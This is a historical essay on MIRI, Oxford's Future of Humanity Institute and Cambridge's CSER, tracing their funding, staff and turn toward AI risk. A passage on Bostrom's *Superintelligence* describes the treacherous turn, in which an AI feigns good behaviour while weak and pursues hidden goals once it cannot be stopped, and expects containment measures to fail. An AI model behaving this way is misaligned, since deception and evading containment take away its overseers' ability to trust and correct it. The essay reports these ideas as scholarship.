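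The institute's supporters had told Karnofsky that people would still build AIs that act for themselves, to gain an advantage over rivals. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore a theory of friendliness, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them. Companies have since built both AI that answers questions and AI that acts on a user's behalf, which supports the prediction that people would not stop at tools but does not show that the institute's mathematics was the right response.

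Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was competent. It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009. Luke Muehlhauser, who became its executive director in 2011, largely accepted the complaints about its past management. He also agreed that it had not written a clear answer to the point about tools.

### From conferences to mathematics

The institute changed direction soon afterwards. It held a workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012, sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University in December, and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. In April Muehlhauser announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of friendly AI. Karnofsky's criticism probably encouraged the change, though Muehlhauser had started reforming the institute before Karnofsky published it.

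One problem the researchers studied concerns an AI that rewrites its own program. To be safe, it might accept a new version only after proving that the new version's reasoning is sound. But if the new version uses the same rules of proof, the AI has to prove that its own rules are sound, and the logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove even its own consistency. The institute's researchers looked for ways an AI could trust its successors without such a proof. This work had little to do with transhumanism, and mathematicians could contribute to it without sharing transhumanist goals such as living forever. By July 2022 the institute had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

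In January 2024 the institute announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to developing superintelligence. Yudkowsky still defended the book's central claim in the January 2026 debate.

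## Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and its move from enhancement to AI

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024, was founded with a small part of a very large gift to the University of Oxford. The Singularity Institute, by comparison, depended in its early years on donors who already shared its founders' outlook. FHI spent its first years mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, but by 2014 it was best known for a book about superintelligent AI.

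### James Martin's gift

Bostrom taught at Yale until 2002, then joined Oxford's philosophy faculty as a British Academy postdoctoral fellow. He expected to study existential risk alongside an ordinary teaching post, according to Sophie McBain's 2014 New Statesman profile, which the Oxford Martin School republished. Then he met James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, written more than 100 books, and thought the twenty-first century would make or break civilisation.

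Ough gives the fullest account of what followed. Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin planned to pay for research on the future at Oxford, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. Members of the institute tell a more dramatic story, in which the university seated Bostrom and Martin together at a donors' dinner and Bostrom won Martin over by talking about existential risk and transhumanism. Ough calls this anecdote second-hand, and neither man has confirmed it. Martin died in 2013, and Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point and that he could not remember which dinner happened when.

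Martin's gift in 2005 founded what is now the Oxford Martin School. Ough puts the gift at more than £70 million, then the largest in the university's history, and McBain puts it at $150 million. The School's page *The Future of Humanity Institute* confirms that FHI began that year with School funding. The initial grant covered a few people for three years. With extensions, it came to £1.3 million by 2012, according to Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). That is less than 2 per cent of Martin's gift. Sandberg worked at the institute from January 2006 until it closed, and he describes his report as a kind of oral history that is neither unbiased nor complete.

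The Future of Humanity Institute announced four initial research programmes on an undated web page from before it had its own site. The first was on the biggest threats to the survival of the human species. The second was on ways to improve cognition, healthy lifespan, mood and reproductive choice, and the third was on the ethics of such enhancement and public opinion of it. The fourth covered radical technologies such as molecular manufacturing and AI. Two of the four programmes were therefore about enhancement, but the institute planned to study risk from the start.

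### The first staff

Sandberg recalls only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists four by December 2006, so one may have had other funding. The table lists the main early researchers and associates, and the people who joined as the institute turned to AI. "None" means only that the histories of the institute mention no tie to the transhumanist movement.

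| Person | Post and subject | Documented transhumanist tie |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Director from 2005 | Co-founded the World Transhumanist Association |
| Anders Sandberg | Researcher from January 2006, enhancement and brain emulation | Founded the Swedish group Aleph, wrote to the Extropians' list |
| Rebecca Roache | Researcher from 2006, ethics of enhancement | None |
| Rafaela Hillerbrand | Researcher from December 2006 to October 2008, decisions under uncertainty | None |
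| Nicholas Shackel | Researcher from December 2006, theoretical ethics | None |
| Toby Ord | Early recruit, moral philosophy and risk | None |
| Robin Hanson | Associate, economics and forecasting | Regular contributor to the Extropians' list |
| Peter Taylor | Associate, risk and insurance | None |
| Milan Ćirković | Associate from 2008, extraterrestrial life and risk | None |
| Eric Drexler | Researcher from 2011, nanotechnology | Spoke at the 1994 Extropian conference |
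| Stuart Armstrong | Researcher from 2011, AI safety | None |
| Daniel Dewey | Researcher from 2012, AI safety | None |

Ough calls Drexler an early hire, but Sandberg's date of 2011 makes him a fairly late one.

Transhumanists led the institute, but most of the people they recruited were not known as transhumanists, partly because Bostrom did not fully control hiring. Philosophers from outside the institute sat on the appointment panels, and Sandberg says that they wanted candidates whose work other academics could follow. FHI also shared offices for years with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which Savulescu directed. At first, Bostrom and Sandberg lodged with Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of his time.

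### The case for cleverer people

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. Researchers from FHI and Oxford's Uehiro Centre handled the part on cognitive enhancement, which means improving abilities such as memory, attention and reasoning. Sandberg admits that they delivered the papers and workshops the EU was paying for while protecting some time for the questions that interested them more.

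One of the papers he singles out is *The Reversal Test* (2006), by Bostrom and Ord, which responds to people who think that raising everyone's intelligence would do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether lowering it slightly would be an improvement. Those who answer no must think that human intelligence is already at or near the best possible level. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so they should be able to explain it. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias, a preference for the present state of affairs merely because it is the present one.

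Natural selection has worked on the human brain for a very long time, and tampering with a well-adjusted organ often makes it worse. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg addressed this problem by suggesting a question to ask of any proposed enhancement: why had people not already evolved to have it? Sometimes the answer is reassuring. A more active brain uses more energy, for example, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce but is a trivial one now. Or the change might make people happier without giving them more children, in which case natural selection would not have favoured it. If nobody can find such an answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback.

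Other objections concern how people would become cleverer. A healthy person who takes a drug risks side effects without the benefit of a cure. The rich might get the drugs first. If every candidate takes them before an examination, nobody's rank improves, but anyone who abstains falls behind and may feel forced to take them too. Defenders reply that intelligence does more than help people compete, since everyone gains from a better medicine or a competent pilot. That is a fair answer to the objection about examinations, but it does not remove the pressure on people who would rather not take the drugs. The reversal test does not help here either, because a person can agree that higher average intelligence would be good and still object to the means of achieving it.

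This work did well by ordinary academic standards. Oxford University Press published *Human Enhancement*, edited by Savulescu and Bostrom, in 2009. According to Timelines Wiki, Bostrom and Sandberg's survey of cognitive enhancement was FHI's most cited article by 2011.

### A plan for copying a brain

On 26 and 27 May 2007 FHI held a workshop on whole brain emulation at St Hilda's College, with specialists in neuroscience, computer modelling and AI. Sandberg and Bostrom published the result in 2008 as *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. They divided the task into stages that engineers could study separately. Someone would first have to preserve a brain and scan it in very fine detail, probably after cutting it into thin slices. Software would then have to turn the images into a model of the cells, their connections and their behaviour. Finally, a computer would have to run the model fast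 enough and simulate a body and surroundings for it.

The hardest question was how much detail the copy would need. If a map of the connections and some simple rules for how neurons fire are enough, the computing task is enormous but imaginable. If individual molecules matter, it may be infeasible. The plan also assumes that a mind depends on the computation its brain carries out, so that a machine running the same computation would produce the same mind. In *Quantity of Experience*, Bostrom (2006) had considered whether, on this assumption, running the same brain program twice produces twice as much experience. He concluded that it depends on how the copies run, and that an amount of experience could be fractional.

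The roadmap for whole brain emulation came more directly from transhumanism than any of FHI's other early projects. Extropians had discussed uploading for years, and Ough notes that it might one day be humanity's best long-term answer to biological death. The roadmap turned that hope into a list of technical requirements, which a neuroscientist could criticise without caring about immortality. FHI held a second workshop in 2023, jointly with the Foresight Institute. Sandberg, an enthusiast, wrote afterwards that many of the "blue-sky visions of 2007 are now practical reality", though nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

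### Risk becomes a field

FHI was publishing on catastrophe from its first months. In December 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom published a short paper in *Nature* on accidents that could destroy a planet, such as a collapse of the vacuum of space. The Earth has lasted more than four billion years, but this does not show that such accidents are rare, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life* summarises the argument by saying that this gives a false sense of security. Tegmark and Bostrom looked at the ages of planets instead. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, before one destroyed their planets. The Earth formed relatively late, which suggests that natural disasters of this kind strike a planet less than once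 in a billion years.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg later examined another common mistake, in *Probing the Improbable*. When scientists calculate that an experiment has a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, the calculation itself may be wrong. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the scientists' argument is sound. Suppose the argument puts the risk at one in a billion. If one such argument in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and a flawed argument leaves a one in a thousand chance of disaster, the full probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. They applied this to fears that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth and found the existing safety analyses somewhat flawed. The result is a reason to check a calculation by several independent methods, rather than evidence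 that accelerators are dangerous.

Both papers would have interested physicists and risk analysts who had never heard of the Extropians, and FHI invited such people to Oxford in July 2008 for its Global Catastrophic Risks conference. The conference ran from 17 to 20 July, according to the LessWrong post *link dump future of humanity institute technical reports*, and a day of policy discussion followed on the 21st. The guests included both transhumanists and people from the older tradition of nuclear warnings. Yudkowsky spoke about AI, and James Hughes of the World Transhumanist Association attended. So did Joseph Cirincione, the president of an American foundation that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Sir Crispin Tickell, who ran a programme on policy foresight at Martin's school.

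The organisers asked participants to guess the chances of various disasters before 2100. The median guess for human extinction was 19 per cent. Participants rated superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons as the most likely single causes, at 5 per cent each. The survey was informal, and people at a conference on catastrophe are unlikely to be a representative sample of experts. But it shows that people around FHI already ranked AI at or near the top of the list three years before the institute made it a main subject.

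*Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Ćirković, came out that September. It had chapters on asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism, nanotechnology and AI. Because the title used the broader term, contributors who studied survivable disasters did not have to accept Bostrom's views about the long-term future. Sandberg considers the conference an important step in creating an academic community. FHI also tried to reach business. Taylor set up the Lighthill Risk Network to bring scientific knowledge of risk to insurers.

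### The chapter that became *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk as a whole. According to Sandberg, the chapter on AI soon got "out of hand" because the subject was deeper and wider than Bostrom had expected. The chapter became a separate project that replaced the planned book.

Bostrom already had an early manuscript to circulate at the Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011, FHI's first conference with an explicit focus on AI. Demis Hassabis spoke there for DeepMind, which he had just founded with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. A second meeting in December 2012 took place alongside the annual conference of researchers trying to build general AI, so people worried about the technology met its developers. FHI had meanwhile hired Armstrong and Dewey to work on AI safety. Dewey, a software engineer at Google, had written to Ord for help with a problem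 about safe AI that he could not solve. Ord did not know the answer either and invited him to Oxford to discuss it.

Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. He described several routes to an intellect far beyond ours, including AI, whole brain emulation and the biological enhancement of people, so FHI's earlier subjects became part of its study of superintelligence. He thought enhancement would probably be too slow and too limited to reach that level first, though smarter people might help build the machines that did.

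To discuss how fast a machine might improve, he used a simple relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Once a machine does most of the work of improving itself, that effort increases with its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only at a constant rate if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Bostrom thought the rise was more likely to take days or months than decades. Hanson had argued the opposite in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. The formula shows what they disagreed about but doesn't settle it, because nobody knew how to measure either quantity.

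Bostrom argued that if a machine's intelligence rose quickly, the project that built it might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to control the world. The machine's goals would then matter enormously, and Bostrom agreed with the Singularity Institute that they would probably be dangerous unless its designers took great care.

The book argues that years of good behaviour while an AI is weak are poor evidence that it is safe to release, if the AI is clever enough to understand its position. Such an AI would behave well even if it had bad goals, because its makers would otherwise switch it off. It would pursue those goals only when they could no longer stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.

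He sorted the possible safeguards into two groups. Designers can limit what the machine can do, for instance by isolating it or setting tripwires that shut it down, and they can try to shape its goals. He expected the limits to fail eventually against a machine much more intelligent than the people guarding it, so its goals would have to be right. He thought it safer to have the machine work out what people would want on reflection than to write a list of values by hand.

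The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. In 2015 Bostrom spoke about the dangers of future technologies at the United Nations. McBain reports that Bostrom told the audience at a London launch that experts broadly agreed human-level AI would arrive within 50 years. But Sandberg writes that the institute's own surveys found little consensus, and that there is good reason to doubt experts' forecasts anyway.

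One of the most thorough objections came from inside FHI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that people often have little need for a single machine with goals of its own. A large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task, could provide much the same benefits and would be closer to what engineers and companies normally build. Karnofsky had made a similar case for tools in 2012. If they are right, the treacherous turn is a danger of one design, which people could choose not to build.

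### What the mission statements show

Sandberg's report includes an appendix of the descriptions that FHI put on its website over the years.

| Date | Wording |
|---|---|
| October 2005 | New technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition" |
| October 2007 | New technology "may affect the human condition in fundamental ways" |
| October 2008 | "excellent scholarship" on "big picture questions for humanity" |
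| October 2010 | "careful thinking" about "humanity and its prospects" |
| October 2011 | "the choices that will shape humanity's long-term future" |
| October 2016 | "crucial considerations for humanity's future" |
| October 2017 | "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future" |
| November 2020 | what people can do to ensure "a flourishing long-term future" |

By October 2007 the institute's description of itself no longer mentioned the idea that human beings themselves might change. This was the description's most transhumanist phrase, and the institute dropped it when its research was also at its most transhumanist. ENHANCE was still running, and the brain-emulation workshop had taken place only five months earlier. The new wording was easier for a philosophy faculty to accept, though Sandberg does not say that this was the reason for the change. From 2011 the descriptions emphasise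 the long term. None of them mentions AI or extinction, so they are a poor guide to when the agenda changed.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)'s *Archived Papers* lists three technical reports from 2008, two on catastrophic risk and one on brain emulation. Of the six from 2010 to 2013, three are about AI. No report in the series is about enhancement, but this proves little, because FHI could publish that work in ordinary journals and kept the series for papers that were too brief, technical or unusual for them. By 2016, enhancement was no longer among FHI's core research areas, which its *Annual Review 2016* lists as AI safety, AI strategy, biotechnology safety and "macrostrategy", the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term future.

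### Following the money

Sandberg also gives the main sources of income up to 2016. The Martin School provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and a further £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. The insurer Amlin gave £0.9 million from 2013 to 2016, and private individuals gave £760,000. Of this total of about £4.2 million, 60 per cent came from the Martin School and roughly a fifth each from Amlin and from individuals. The list has no figure for the EU's contribution to ENHANCE, and it leaves out two research awards that FHI won in 2015, after *Superintelligence* had made the institute famous.

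FHI worked on enhancement partly because of money. Sandberg writes that members sometimes had to study less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". He quotes a comment from a 2011 LessWrong discussion, whose writer explained on the institute's behalf that without enough private donations "we have to chase academic funding pots". The EU's money for enhancement ended in 2008, and by 2010 the research was winding down. The Oxford Martin School did not intend to support its institutes permanently either. In *ideas into action*, the school calls itself a "kickstarter" for new research, which other funders would later take over.

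There is less evidence that funders asked for work on AI. The School's second grant, through a programme that began in September 2011, was for research on the effects of future technology in general. By then Bostrom had been working on his book for about two years, and the first AI conference had already taken place. One of the programme's best-known results was Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that automation might threaten 47 per cent of jobs, which has little to do with superintelligence. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were creating a hidden danger by relying on the same few catastrophe models, since an error in one could hurt many companies at once. Sandberg says that this work was useful but "not a natural fit".

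The main uncertainty is how much private donors influenced FHI's move to AI. FHI reported about ten gifts between 2008 and 2010, and in 2014 it was still not publishing details of individual donors. One supporter, Jaan Tallinn, told a Cambridge philosopher that he was more likely to die because of AI than of cancer. If donors preferred AI to other subjects, their money may have had more influence than its share of FHI's funding would suggest, because FHI could spend it more freely than a research grant. But no published document shows that a donor set FHI's agenda before 2014.

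### Respectability, progress in AI and Sandberg's account

FHI would have stayed with enhancement if it had wanted academic respectability above all. Oxford was strong in applied ethics, the subject's home discipline. The James Martin 21st Century School's *BEP Newsletter* (2006), from a sister programme on the ethics of biology, reported that a well-known ranking had placed the university in the top group for applied ethics. Existential risk was a much odder specialism. Bostrom told McBain that the early transhumanists he met online had been "mainly crackpots", and that serious researchers might avoid the field for fear of being taken for crackpots themselves. Concern for respectability probably shaped the institute's wording, hiring and choice of early projects, but it would have discouraged the move to AI.

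Progress in AI came too late to have started FHI's move from enhancement to AI. Sandberg says Bostrom began his book in 2009, before the striking advances in machine learning, when most mainstream thinkers did not see AI as moving fast. Ough connects the move with the early 2010s, when a long period of disappointment in AI research was ending, which is about right for the institute as a whole. Later successes in AI made FHI's choice look sensible and gave it engineers to talk to, which must have made the new agenda easier to keep.

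The remaining explanation, which Sandberg gives, is the members' own priorities. He says that by about 2010 enhancement seemed likely to have little effect over the coming years compared with catastrophic risk and AI, and that the academic debate about it had settled into fixed positions. He presents this as FHI's normal method, which was to pick a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, and move on once others had taken it up.

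His account should be read with some caution. He wrote it in the year the institute closed, with help from former colleagues, and he presents each abandoned subject as a success. He also makes the choice sound freer than his own remarks about money suggest. A group that can no longer get grants for a subject may sincerely come to think that it matters less.

The older documents mostly support him, however. Bostrom had written a paper in 1997 on when computers might be powerful enough for human-level AI, and he had discussed badly programmed superintelligence in his 2002 paper on existential risks. The institute's founding page listed both AI and threats to survival. Bostrom also sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board, according to the University of Oxford, and had known Yudkowsky since the days of the Extropians' list. The concern with AI was therefore older than FHI and came at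 least partly from the same circle as the interest in enhancement. Most likely, the members' priorities decided the direction of the change, while the end of the EU grant, and later of the School's broader one, affected its timing.

Sandberg had no obvious reason to play down enhancement, because he never gave it up. While FHI was hiring people to work on AI, he kept writing with colleagues at the Uehiro Centre about drugs that might strengthen or weaken romantic love.

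## Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create the video-calling service Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the cosmologist Martin Rees. Tallinn had begun to worry about AI after reading blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a former Extropian. Rees, who had written *Our Final Century*, had come to his own worries as a scientist. The centre's research soon covered far more than AI.

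### From a roadside café to a Copenhagen taxi

Tallinn told the story in a talk to AI researchers, apparently at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, put the text online. He had come across Yudkowsky's writing in 2007 or 2008 and thought it contained an important logical argument. In March 2009 they met in a café beside a Californian highway and talked for four hours. Tallinn left convinced that people should take seriously Yudkowsky's claim that advanced AI will turn out badly by default, even though the Singularity Institute belonged to neither industry nor academia.

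He put this down to his training. A computer can perform a billion steps and the output will still follow from the input, so programmers learn to trust logic. Tallinn thought that if an argument is precise enough that someone could in principle turn it into code, people should judge it without regard to who makes it. At the Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco in 2018, he said that he looks for a bug in an argument and, if he finds none, gives its conclusion some probability. He also said that programmers are often certain their code will work until they run it. Failing to find a bug in an argument about superintelligence is therefore fairly weak evidence, because nobody can test the argument as a programmer tests code.

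In 2009, Peter Thiel was almost the only influential person listening to Yudkowsky. Tallinn thought he could help by giving Yudkowsky's arguments "reputational support", which would make them more credible to people who judge an argument by its source. He began using his standing in the software business to get them a hearing. He didn't remember having an explicit plan, so his account may make the strategy look neater than it was. It was also a slightly odd strategy for him, because he thought people should stop judging arguments by their source.

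In the summer of 2011, Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Price, who was soon to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge. Price (2013) wrote in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, published in the New York Times, that Tallinn thought an accident with AI was as likely to kill him as heart disease or cancer. Price already knew about the intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone with "their feet so firmly on the ground" in software.

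In 2018 Tallinn said that Price had explicitly given this as his reason for taking existential risk seriously. That slightly overstates what Price wrote. Tallinn's reputation got Price's attention, but Price added that he had not yet seen a strong case for being quite so pessimistic, and he made his own case.

Price's case has three steps. First, human intelligence is an accident of biology, because the brain had to fit through a birth canal, run on limited energy and evolve from whatever was there before. Second, it explains our success as a species and has barely changed for thousands of years. Third, technology will probably let us escape the biological limits, either by altering our own minds or by building machines that can do what our brains do. Intelligence would then begin to change, and Price saw no compelling reason to be confident that humans would come through the change well.

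He expected most people to dispute the third step. He replied that we can inspect the brain, so if we come to understand it, we will know how to do the same thing artificially, at least in principle. He also asked doubters to say how far machines could get and, if machines could match a fish or an early mammal, what biology did next that no machine could ever do. He argued that it didn't help to object that computers will never write philosophy, because a machine might control its surroundings better than we do without that ability.

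These replies make machine intelligence look possible, but they do little to show that it is near or would harm anyone. Price gave only a brief version of the argument about badly chosen goals, in which a furniture-making machine seizes resources people need. He relied more on an argument for caution, borrowing Tallinn's comparison with a seat belt, which is worth wearing even when an accident is unlikely.

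Price already knew Rees, then master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society. Price decided he could be a catalyst between "these two activists" and their circles, and took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity.

Tallinn thought the centre more or less solved the reputation problem. He called its name "strategically chosen" and said that the backing of Cambridge and a distinguished advisory board would make the topic very hard to dismiss on purely reputational grounds. The board's early members included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers. Tallinn sometimes joked that CSER's main contribution had been a standard answer to the question "existential risks? says who?" Such a board can get an argument a hearing, but Hawking's work on black holes was not evidence for or against Yudkowsky's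 claims about AI.

### Investing in order to be heard

Tallinn also tried to persuade the people who were building AI. In early 2011 he heard Demis Hassabis present his research at a conference, possibly FHI's meeting that January, and spoke to him afterwards. The conversation led Tallinn to invest in DeepMind and join its board. He later did something similar on a smaller scale with Vicarious, another AI company. He called this "invest-to-be-heard", and said he put money into start-ups so that he could hang around in their kitchens and talk about AI safety to anyone who would listen.

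The role made Tallinn uneasy at times. Over lunch one day, Hassabis showed him a video of DeepMind's program playing the Atari game Breakout, which it had learned to win by sending the ball behind the wall of bricks. Tallinn admired this as a technologist, but he also thought it was a toy version of how a disaster would begin, with a machine suddenly showing an ability nobody expected.

As evidence that the method worked, Tallinn said both companies had signed an open letter calling for AI that is safe as well as capable. Signing a letter is easy for a company. DeepMind had also helped to organise the conference where he was speaking, which is better evidence but doesn't show that it built its systems differently. An investor's money also helps to pay for the technology itself. By 2018 Tallinn was supporting non-profits almost exclusively, because he thought an organisation trying both to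 do good and to make a profit would be great at neither.

### A centre without researchers

The founders announced CSER in November 2012, before they had premises, staff or long-term funding. Price then asked FHI for help. In January 2013 the two institutes applied to the European Research Council for money to create "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees and Bostrom led the bid with Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who works on sustainability and what we owe later generations.

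Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's academic manager, became CSER's acting manager in 2013 and at first split his time between Oxford and Cambridge. According to CSER's page *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, he had a doctorate in genomics and had set up FHI's project with the insurer Amlin. Tallinn had hoped that the rivalry between the two universities would make both institutes work harder, but he found that the researchers had too strong a sense of community for that.

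The European bid failed at a late stage. In *Update on establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh told LessWrong readers that reviewers had ranked the bid very highly, but that it asked for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline. A British research council turned down another proposal in much the same way. When a reader asked why the founders didn't pay for the centre themselves, Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that Price and Rees were not that rich and that Tallinn was already funding other organisations. He added that a centre funded by respected academic bodies would probably look more reputable than one funded by its organisers.

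*A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) shows how little money CSER had. Nick Beckstead worked at FHI and warned that he might be asking easy questions. Tallinn had given £60,000 to start CSER, and a further £24,000 had allowed Ó hÉigeartaigh to increase his time there from 30 to 80 per cent. Someone had also promised £50,000 a year, expected to last three years, but this was about £20,000 a year less than CSER needed to employ one postdoctoral researcher. FHI was spending about £700,000 a year at the time.

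CSER's first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. This is probably why a later University of Cambridge job advertisement, *Director (Fixed term)*, says the centre was established in 2015. The centre's main project was on managing extreme technological risk, and one of its backers was the Templeton World Charity Foundation, according to the foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*.

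In 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to create a sister centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which was a collaboration between Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. It opened in 2016 with a £10 million grant to study AI over ten years, more than a hundred times what Tallinn and the second donor had given CSER by the spring of 2014. The new centre may have made it easier for CSER to hire people for other subjects, though CSER continued to study AI.

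### How transhumanist was the agenda?

FHI started with four research programmes, two of them about human enhancement. CSER never had a programme on enhancement, which is the clearest sign that it did not simply copy the Oxford institute. CSER lists its research areas as biological risks, environmental risks, AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general.

The founders shared some transhumanist expectations. Price's third step is close to the forecast that Robin Hanson once proposed as the definition of a transhumanist, and Price asked whether "we" might end up "entirely posthuman". But he described this as a cause for concern. Tallinn has the strongest personal link to transhumanism. By 2018 he had invested in Nectome, a company that tries to preserve the information in a brain by a process that kills the brain. Yet in his earlier talk he had no patience with people who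 ask whether a machine takeover might be a natural step in cosmic evolution, a view close to Hans Moravec's, and he would ask them whether they had children.

In 2013 Price described existential risks as, roughly, catastrophic risks to our species that are "our fault" because they come from human technologies. He considered asteroids and volcanoes better studied and probably less dangerous. His definition left out the loss of humanity's potential, and so excluded Bostrom's most transhumanist category, a comfortable future in which nobody becomes posthuman. It also allowed disagreement about which technology to fear. Rees wrote mainly about biotechnology. A Cambridge zoologist told Price that his own greatest fear was designer bacteria and that he found the danger from AI comparatively far-fetched.

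Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a longer list when the journalist Richard Sergay interviewed him some years later for a series about the Templeton foundation's grants. He named nuclear war, climate change, the loss of species, biotechnology and AI. He worried that two degrees of warming might set off feedbacks that lead to three, four or more. On the loss of species, he repeated a comparison from a lecture that the biologist Paul Ehrlich had given for CSER. Removing one or two rivets from an aeroplane may do nothing, but removing more will eventually make a wing fall off. He thought AI was not yet capable enough to cause a global catastrophe but might become so within 20 to 50 years.

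His definition of existential risk was closer to Bostrom's than Price's had been, since it included threats that could permanently and drastically reduce our "potential for future flourishing". His examples, neither of which depends on posthumans, were nuclear war or climate change that left survivors struggling to rebuild civilisation.

The scientists' concern with the environment was part of CSER almost from the beginning, though the money to hire people to work on it came later. Dasgupta was on the first grant application, and CSER says that workshops it helped to organise at the Vatican, on sustainability and climate, fed into Pope Francis's encyclical on the subject. Francis issued it in June 2015, before CSER's first postdoctoral researchers had started. Transhumanists contributed the argument about AI and much of the idea that these dangers form one subject.

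### Three waves

SJ Beard, who works at CSER, and Émile Torres have tried to fit such changes into a history of the whole field. They describe three "waves" of research, distinguished by their definitions, values, classifications and methods. They place themselves in the third, so their account of the earlier two is partly a criticism. The table gives the main differences, with approximate starting dates.

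| Wave | What researchers want to prevent | Values | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist, from 2002 | Anything that stops humanity from reaching its full potential | Transhumanism and total utilitarianism | Tracing each danger from its cause, and reasoning from our place in history |
| Longtermist, from about 2009 | The loss of a large part of the future's expected value | Doing the most good, with future people included | Ranking causes, estimating probabilities and surveying experts |
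| Systemic, from about 2014 | Extinction, the collapse of civilisation and other global catastrophes | No single ethical theory | Studying how connected systems fail |

Like the doomsday argument, Bostrom's simulation argument is based on our place in history. He argued that one of three things is true: humanity will die out before it can run many simulated worlds, it will be able to run them but choose not to, or we are almost certainly living in one now. For someone who gives each possibility a one-third chance, the chance of early extinction would rise to one half if physicists showed that we are not in a simulation. Beard and Torres report that most outsiders are sceptical of such arguments.

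The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund ways of doing the most good. Its members rank problems by how neglected, tractable and important they are. Because so few people were working on AI safety, it could rank first even for someone who thought another disaster was more likely. Effective altruists also look beyond measures against particular dangers to "broad" strategies, such as improving education, science and political systems, which Beckstead discussed.

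Third-wave researchers start with the things that keep people alive and ask how they might fail. In a 2014 paper, an early example of this approach, the risk scholar Seth Baum and the environmental modeller Itsuki Handoh combined existential risk with planetary boundaries, the limits beyond which environmental change becomes dangerous. They asked how much change society could adapt to, and at what point the chance of irreversible harm would rise from almost nothing to near certainty. Beard and Torres consider the framework important, but admit that it is still underdeveloped and that researchers apply it only informally.

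Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, has complained that the field prefers "sexy" risks. These strike suddenly, fall within one discipline and come from technology, which flatters our sense of human ingenuity. Soil erosion, overfishing and water shortages build up slowly, and no single discipline covers them. She also argues on ethical grounds that if a catastrophe is bad because of what it does to people alive at the time, one that kills most of them is nearly as bad as one that kills all of them. A longtermist thinks the second is far worse because it also prevents future generations from existing. Better models of the climate or the food supply will not settle this part of the disagreement, because it is about values.

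Kuhlemann also counts population growth among the neglected dangers, but past predictions about it are a reason for some caution. Paul and Anne Ehrlich warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people could starve, and famine on the scale they expected did not follow. Slow environmental dangers are not necessarily easier to forecast than fast technological ones.

### What to do about a supervolcano

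A supervolcano is a good case for comparing the two methods. Someone who studies one cause at a time follows a chain of events in which the volcano erupts, particles reach the stratosphere and block the sunlight, crops fail all over the world, and people starve. The natural remedy would be to prevent the eruption, but nobody can do that.

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, scholars of disaster law and policy at the University of Copenhagen, borrowed a different scheme from the study of ordinary disasters. It divides a risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is what strikes us, in this case the eruption. The vulnerability is the weakness that makes it deadly, a world food supply that fails without normal sunlight. The exposure is what connects the two, the loss of sunlight over the whole planet. If the sky somehow stayed clear, the same eruption would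 be a regional disaster.

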